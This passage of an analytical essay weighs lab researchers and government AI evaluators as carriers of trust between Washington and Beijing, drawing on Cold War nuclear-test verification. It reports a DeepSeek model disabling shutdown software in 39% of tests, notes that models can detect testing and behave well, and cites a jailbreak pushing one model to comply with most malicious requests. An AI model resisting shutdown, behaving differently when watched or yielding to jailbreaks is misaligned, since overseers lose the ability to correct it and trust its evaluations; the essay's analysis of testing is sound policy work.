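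By those figures, six weeks is between 12% and 23% of the American lead over China. The United States would give up that much only if all its leading companies waited. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, the best American model in January may be as far ahead of the best Chinese one as it would have been anyway. Anthropic then loses ground to its American competitors while the American state loses almost nothing.

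The government did not order any of these pauses, and the president was attacking the idea of a slowdown between the first and the last of them, so they are not restraint by a state. Beijing could still learn a little from Washington's decision to allow them. Suppose a trustworthy Washington would let a company pause with probability 0.95, and an exploitative one would let it pause with probability 0.8, since it might press the company to carry on. The pause would then raise Beijing's trust from 0.4 to just 0.44.

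Some Chinese observers doubted even the companies' motives. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, introduced OpenAI's August pause as the latest fashion in American AI circles for showing off a model's capabilities. A pause might also impress investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause. If pausing is profitable, an exploitative company would do it too. However, Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its value had already swung from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. One day's rise is therefore poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

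Washington could send a much better signal by helping the companies slow down together. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors. If the government allowed the leading labs to delay their models jointly, it would be choosing to risk part of the national lead. A government that planned to use that lead against China would give up much more than one that wanted it only as insurance.

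A company's promise to pause again later would be less reliable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the pledge a core safety commitment. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes pause anyway, but Beijing would have to guess what the company will do next year under pressure from its new shareholders. A researcher at the company is in an even weaker position, since she can't promise that her employer will wait, let alone that her government will.

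### The charge of self-interest

An American lab gains commercially when Chinese competitors cannot buy advanced chips, and Anthropic has campaigned hard to keep those chips from them. Testifying for the company at a US Senate hearing, Tarun Chhabra called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also said that Anthropic refused to serve any majority-Chinese-owned company, wherever it was based. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

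In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei again asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily likened the proposed coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

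Chinese state newspapers have their own reasons to discredit Amodei, who wants to deny China chips, but their suspicion is reasonable. The United States could want what he proposed whether it was trustworthy or exploitative, as with the chip rules of November. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, asked WYSO's reporter what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if Washington was also restricting China's access to computing power.

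Amodei is a known sceptic about China, which ought to make American officials more likely to believe him if he ever said that Beijing would keep to a limit. He has not said so. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Chinese officials also seem to have little reason to confide in him.

The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that some of the labs' warnings go against their own commercial interests. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei conceded in July that a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would protect American companies from competition, though he denied that this was his aim. Officials should therefore give less weight to a lab's warnings about open-weight models or Chinese chips than to its warnings about its own next model when it also delays selling that model.

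Suppose an official puts the probability that the next generation of models will be seriously dangerous at 0.5. A lab would call for chip controls with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't, because it profits either way, so its call raises the official's estimate to only 0.53. The lab would delay its own model with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't, so a delay raises the estimate to 0.8. If good publicity made the lab more willing to pause, so that it would delay a safe model with probability 0.3, a delay would raise the estimate to only 0.57. How much an official can learn from a delay therefore depends heavily on whether 财联社 is right that pausing has become a way to show off.

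Employees can also warn about AI at their own expense. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic that month, before his equity vested, and had warned that AI could kill everyone. He had less to gain from publicity for Anthropic's models than colleagues who kept their shares.

Because these warnings are about the technology, even the most believable one gives a president no new reason to trust Beijing, though it can reduce how much trust he needs before agreeing to restraint.

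### When politics turns against a lab

A lab researcher's usefulness as a carrier of trust also depends on her company's standing with the government in power. Anthropic had taken a tough position on China, but early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War, announced that any organisation doing business with the American military would have to stop dealing with the company. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out that no other AI company, Chinese ones included, faced equivalent sanctions.

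In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, the government's model-testing body, and then replaced him. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The official account, in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), is that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose another scientist, Chris Fall, and "decided to move in a different direction".

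The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but both could be right about why he lost it, since the department's phrase fits almost any reason. If the Post was right, the White House rejected a man with first-hand knowledge of two frontier labs because of where he had gained it. A different administration might see the same career as an advantage. But a Chinese scientist who knew Burns would have lost her contact inside the government before he could do anything.

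Contacts between rival labs are probably more fragile than contacts between universities, because lab researchers know much more that is worth stealing than professors who meet to compare definitions. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. An Anthropic engineer who regularly talked to a friend at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, could now easily be suspected of leaking secrets, even if they discussed only safety.

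### Researchers at Chinese labs

Much less is publicly known about how researchers at Chinese labs see their own government, or whether anyone in it listens to them. One of the few candid statements came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes kernels, the low-level programs that let chips run AI models efficiently. Zhang (2026) translates his widely shared blog post of 13 September in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within a year. He kept working because he believed other companies would destroy his career even if he stopped, so he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

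The American letter describes much the same predicament, in which people keep racing because they expect others to. But Liu did not conclude that he should cooperate with American labs. He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply with everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the best of it. Russell and Yao have had years of meetings in which to overcome such suspicions, while Liu was judging Anthropic from a distance. The company's policy of refusing Chinese-owned customers is unlikely to have eased his distrust.

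His post also hints at how freely he could speak. After describing communism as a possible happy outcome of AI, he stopped, saying he worried the censors would not let more through. He may have been half joking. Still, a Chinese engineer can fairly safely criticise American companies, and can also praise cooperation on safety, which China Daily endorsed in the same article that attacked Amodei's plan. It would be far more dangerous to warn that Beijing would secretly break a limit on training, which is the warning an American official would most want to hear.

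A Chinese lab researcher's reassurance may therefore be worth little even if she knows a great deal. If she had a 0.9 chance of discovering that her state was cheating but only a 0.2 chance of being free to say so, her reassurance would raise Washington's trust from 0.4 to about 0.45, which is no better than that of the lone American researcher who could see only one lab in four.

The head of a Chinese lab might have more to offer if he could reach the country's leadership. He would have few routes to it in a centralised state, as Evangelista found of Soviet scientists, but one receptive leader could impose his advice on every lab in the country. His support for a joint pause would still be ambiguous, because a company that is behind has an interest in stopping the company ahead of it. Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's proposals shows similar wariness towards an American lab. It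 stresses that Anthropic would pause only if well-resourced labs in other countries did so under the same conditions, and it treats the company's emphasis on safety partly as a way of positioning itself.

Published models may be the most durable contact between American and Chinese labs. When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, American researchers can examine the model's abilities and safeguards without travelling to China or knowing anyone there. They can check a Chinese colleague's claims about the model even while their governments are exchanging accusations. But they cannot learn from the model what the company is training next, or whether the Chinese government would stop that training.

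## Government AI evaluators as carriers, compared with lab researchers

Government evaluators, unlike lab researchers, work for the state whose conduct a rival wants to predict. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used official experts to find out whether they could check compliance with limits on nuclear tests. The attempt in 1958 went badly, but another in 1988 worked rather well.

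### Official experts on nuclear tests

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Eight governments, four from each side of the Cold War, had chosen the scientists, and the Soviet Union sent a diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its physicists. In seven weeks the experts agreed on a worldwide monitoring system with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. They estimated that it could tell most earthquakes from underground explosions of five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 doubtful events a year for inspectors to investigate.

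President Eisenhower responded the day after the conference closed, offering to negotiate a test ban and to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. Scientists meeting unofficially could not have expected such a response.

The experts had good seismic records from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. The United States carried out several more in October 1958, and the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 the American delegation announced that the agreed system could identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators suspected the new figures were an excuse to demand more inspections, and at first refused to discuss them. Experts from both sides met again late that year and failed to agree, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet scientists. The 1963 treaty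 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground.

A university seismologist could have corrected the five-kiloton estimate in a journal article. But because official experts had agreed on the estimate, it had become part of each government's negotiating position, and changing it looked like bad faith.

The United States and the Soviet Union organised the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 to settle an argument about the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that they had agreed to in 1974. The United States had not ratified the treaty when the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably broken it. Many seismologists doubted this because the rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of a seismic wave than the rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. A formula that works in Nevada therefore overestimates the size of Soviet explosions.

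On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's power by how fast the blast crushes a cable buried close to the bomb. The Soviet side preferred seismometers, so the teams used both. In June 1990 Gorbachev and President Bush signed new verification protocols that allowed such measurements, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

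Official status gave these teams access that private scientists could never have had. The Americans who set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986 could not have laid a cable beside a live warhead. The governments that ran the experiment were also negotiating the protocols, so nobody had to persuade them to look at the results. The experiment also produced some personal trust. Weapons designers who had never been allowed to meet got to know one another, and some worked together in the 1990s.

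However, the experiment did not make either government want a stricter limit. Both had said for years that they were keeping their tests below 150 kilotons, and both went on testing afterwards. The measurements established the size of two explosions and how to measure others, but they could not show whether the Soviet Union would stop testing if the United States did.

### Who tests AI models for governments

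CAISI is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. (Its official name since this autumn is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) It often tests models before their release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. All of them are voluntary. CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release.

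Since April 2024, the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories have assessed in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help to spread nuclear or radiological weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Anthropic's staff could not do this alone, because judging a model's answers about bomb design requires classified knowledge. The laboratories and Anthropic have also built filters for dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers, so secret testing can still lead to something that people without a security clearance can use.

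Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better funded than its US counterpart, CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes an extra loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. AISI also has more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the contrast is still striking because these models are built in the US.

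Like lab researchers, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it is closer to people who do. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

China presented CnAISDA as its counterpart to these institutes at a Paris summit in February 2025, four months before the founding date MIRI gives. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) names eight member bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the network mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself. Its leaders credibly say that the government supports it, but the exact relationship is unclear.

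Several CnAISDA members test models. An earlier study by Elmgren and Guest, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, describes two. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and apparently also for signs that a model is demanding rights. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has a test that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An American evaluator who wanted to compare results would therefore do better to contact CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory than CnAISDA, although an invitation through CnAISDA might make contact easier.

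### The expertise–authority gap

Xiao used the phrase "expertise-authority gap" for the distance between governments and the companies and universities that understand AI risks. Asia Society finds a similar gap within each government, where the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who decide what happens to them.

In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Anthropic's newest models. CAISI is part of the department and seems to have tested one of the models only days before. Yet Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI's results seem to have made little difference, and nobody in the government has a legal duty to consider them.

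An executive order of 2 June moved authority further away from CAISI. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and NIST only advises. Asia Society treats this as the beginning of classified testing, with CAISI helping the security agencies. Tanner and colleagues are more doubtful, because the order does not directly mention testing and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is deciding which models it covers.

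The NSA has both technical skill and influence, so it comes closest in Washington to closing the gap between the two. But its job includes breaking into foreign computers, which makes it an awkward partner for a Chinese laboratory that wants to exchange findings on hacking.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls registration of generative AI services and requires security assessments of the large language models behind them. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory can assess models, but they may have no say over national-security priorities. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks, but it depends on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua, and lacks the rank to direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the army. An American negotiator could therefore reach a sensible understanding with a Chinese diplomat who cannot carry it out.

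Still, an assessment that got into the CAC might reach Xi quickly. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it, and Asia Society expects him to pass its warnings upward. This route would resemble the narrow but direct access to leaders that Evangelista found in the Soviet Union. However, the prediction is based on an organisation chart, and no public document shows an AI test result reaching Xi this way.

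The gap was much smaller in 1988. Both governments owned the bombs, the test sites and the laboratories that employed the experts, and each side's experts and negotiators worked for the same leaders. Today's evaluators have to ask companies for access to the models and then persuade another part of the government to care about the results.

### Secrecy and politics since June 2026

Foreign experts can learn from an evaluator only what the evaluator is free to share. In June, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally.

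CAISI's position has mostly worsened since then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that its director, Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns in April, resigned in July. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

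By November the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. The same trade-off between access and independence separated Velikhov, who had access, from Sakharov, who had independence. CAISI has lost some independence, and there is little sign yet that it has gained influence in return.

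Classification also makes it harder for government evaluators to act as carriers. An American official with a clearance can read a secret assessment and believe it, but his Chinese counterpart hears only that the Americans have evidence they won't show. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published threshold for dangerous hacking could reveal what the NSA can do or what it fears. But Soviet teams took their own readings in Nevada in 1988, and no Chinese team has been offered comparable access to an American model.

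### How Beijing may read American test results

In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The result is useful, and a Chinese laboratory could repeat the test. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promoted the report as evidence of American dominance. Asia Society says CAISI's link to such assessments, which are sometimes politicised, makes it an awkward diplomatic partner.

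Many Chinese readers will suspect a commercial motive. In September 2026 the magazine 文化纵横 translated an American think tank's warning about Chinese AI, and the news site 虎嗅网 (2026) republished the translation. In its introduction, the magazine said the warning's various "security threats" served to lobby the American state to suppress China. The magazine does not speak for Beijing, and it was discussing a think tank rather than CAISI. But the think tank had asked the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major model release, and CAISI is the obvious office to write it.

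Suppose a Chinese official puts the probability that a new Chinese model is dangerous at 0.5. He thinks CAISI would call it dangerous with probability 0.9 if it were, and 0.7 if it weren't. A critical report would then raise his estimate only to 0.56, while a report that cleared the model would lower it to 0.25. Like the biased advisers discussed earlier, CAISI would be most informative when it argued against its government's interest. If it published its methods, the official's own testers could repeat the work, and he would not have to guess at CAISI's motives.

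In Washington, by contrast, even a good test result may not reassure anyone. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a report that Chinese models may differ in their behaviour and security "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The worry has a technical basis, since a model can detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. But no test can raise officials' trust if they treat a bad result as proof of danger and a good one as proof of concealment.

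Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still speak of China as catching up or winning. "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions," she writes. This may be too strong, because the disclosure of what Mythos could do did influence the administration. But that disclosure showed officials a new danger, and it may be much harder for a test to remove a fear they already have.

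### Contacts that barely exist

American and Chinese evaluators have almost no working relationship to build on. Asia Society reports that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even at international meetings both attended. When the Commerce Department launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among the ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had been slow to create an institute. There is no public sign that China has joined since.

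China is building its own institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. If China and the United States develop separate tests, their evaluators will find it harder to settle disagreements about a model. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent announced in November could reduce this problem, if it happens.

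Outsiders also have little information about how Chinese companies test their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine large Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to Arab48 (2026). Only nine of those had results available by the time of release. SemiAnalysis stressed that the companies may have run many tests without publishing them. A Chinese evaluator may therefore know far more than she can disclose. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. It also describes how the Chinese lab Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws that its model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

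### The two carriers compared

| Question | Lab researchers | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What do they know about their own state? | A great deal about one company's models, often months early, but little about secret government work | Something about several companies' models, if the companies provide them, and in a few cases about classified work |
| Will sceptical officials believe them? | Mostly when a warning hurts their own company | More readily at home, since they have nothing to sell; rivals may think they are repeating the official line |
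| Can they reach the leaders who decide? | Heads of American labs can, but few employees can; little is known about Chinese labs | Usually only through several layers of officials; AISI is closer to the top than CAISI |
| Whom can they commit? | At most their company, and only if its chief executive agrees | Nobody, unless officials have already agreed to act on the results |
| Would their contacts survive worse relations? | Personal contacts might not, because of the fear of leaks, but published models stay available | Probably not, since either government can end official contacts at will |

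Evaluators have a wider view than lab researchers, but their personal assurances are not more valuable. In the earlier example, an exploitative Washington would cheat on a training limit at one of four labs, and reassurance from a researcher who could see one lab raised Beijing's trust from 0.4 to about 0.45. Suppose an evaluator who dealt with all four labs would notice the cheating half the time, because a company can keep a model from her, and would be free to warn Chinese colleagues in only a tenth of those cases. Her reassurance would raise Beijing's trust to just 0.41, because she works for the government she is vouching for and Beijing has little reason to think she could contradict it.

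Evaluators and lab researchers are both more useful when they can show people how to run a test than when they tell them what to believe. Evaluators have the advantage that officials in their own governments are less likely to dismiss their results as marketing. Lab researchers can work faster and in more depth, because they know how the company trained the model and can change it.

### Following one finding

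In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations on a new DeepSeek model. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2%. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun used only the interface open to any developer and took no money from DeepSeek. The following three cases use this test to compare the routes, and everything in them after the results' publication is hypothetical.

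Suppose first that an engineer at an American lab reads the report. She could repeat the test within days and try variations, since her company has probably seen similar behaviour. If she found that a certain kind of training caused it, she could publish the remedy or send it to a friend at DeepSeek, who might fix the next version without asking any official. The model would become safer, but trust between the governments would not change. She would also risk being suspected of leaking secrets, and her employer might object to her explaining its training methods to a competitor. If her company announced the finding instead, Chinese readers would see it as an American firm disparaging a cheaper product.

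CAISI could repeat the same test and brief the Commerce Department and the security agencies, though its report would probably stay secret under the present rules. In China, CAICT could do the same and inform the industry ministry. Each government might then learn the same fact from its own experts without knowing that the other had too. That could still help, because a leader who came to see loss of control as a greater danger would need less trust before agreeing to restraint, as the figures from Roussel and colleagues showed. But he would have no new evidence about the rival and no way of knowing whether its leader had also changed his mind.

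A combined route would divide the work between labs, evaluators and officials:

1. Officials in both countries agree on a test and on what follows from it. For example, neither would allow the release of a model that disabled shutdown software in more than 1% of runs.
2. Labs in both countries give evaluators their newest models before release, with enough information about the training to make hidden behaviour easier to find.
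3. American and Chinese evaluators run the test on both countries' models and compare results.
4. Officials hold back any model that fails, and the evaluators test it again after the lab has changed it.

The officials have to commit themselves before they know the results. Otherwise the government whose model failed would have every reason to attack the test, and its rival to defend it. The events of 1959 also suggest that the agreement should specify in advance how and when evaluators may revise the 1% limit, because AI tests go out of date much faster than seismology does. A correction made on an agreed timetable is less likely to look like a trick.

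This arrangement could raise trust as well as improve safety, because a state with something to hide would be less willing to join. If a trustworthy China would agree to such tests with probability 0.6 and an exploitative one with probability 0.2, China's agreement would raise Washington's trust from 0.4 to about 0.67, enough for restraint in the running example. The tests would have to cover unreleased models, though. If they covered only models anyone could already download, an exploitative China might agree with probability 0.5, and trust would rise to only 0.44.

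Access would be a much bigger concession for the United States than for China. CAISI can download many Chinese models and test them without asking, while the leading American companies keep their weights private. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a system properly without access to it, but people in Washington tend to hear this as a demand for American technology, according to Asia Society. American consent would therefore be a strong signal, but it is unlikely. More modestly, each country's evaluators could test their own companies' models by a shared method and exchange the scores. That would protect more secrets, but each side would have to trust the other's evaluators not to lie.

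Even two willing governments could struggle to use evaluators this way. One lab, one evaluator and one group of officials in each country would have to cooperate. If each of the six cooperated independently with probability 0.9, all six would cooperate only 53% of the time. The voluntary American agreements look especially weak, since a company that expected its model to fail could stop providing it. A company could also give evaluators a safer version than the one it used itself.

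### When to use which route

Contacts between labs are best for faults that a company can fix and that both governments want fixed. They are fast, and because nobody is asked to show restraint, they require very little trust between states. Published models and methods make this route more durable than private friendships do. It has already worked in a limited way, as American and Chinese researchers routinely use one another's published tests.

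Government evaluators are more useful when their own leaders doubt a company's warning, or when a test requires classified knowledge, as with nuclear weapons. AISI might also help when Washington and Beijing are not speaking. It can examine American models closely, and Britain has less of a national champion to protect because London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Chinese officials would probably discount a close American ally's praise of an American model, but they might well believe its criticism. This is an inference from how biased advisers work, and there is no public evidence that Chinese officials have acted on a British test.

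The combined route is worth the effort only when leaders on both sides already want a limit and mainly doubt whether the other side would keep it. That was roughly the situation in 1988. There is less evidence of it in 2026, when the American president opposed "globalist regulation" and the official talks produced a channel for incidents but no limits. If leaders don't want a limit, evaluators can still compare methods, which would save time if the politics changed.

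The United States and China have never announced a joint test of a frontier model, so the case for the combined route rests on reasoning about incentives and on the nuclear precedent. That precedent may be too encouraging, because a bomb's yield is a single number that is fixed once the bomb has gone off, while a model can have thousands of abilities, some of which nobody has thought to test. A company can also retrain a model the day after both countries' evaluators have passed it.
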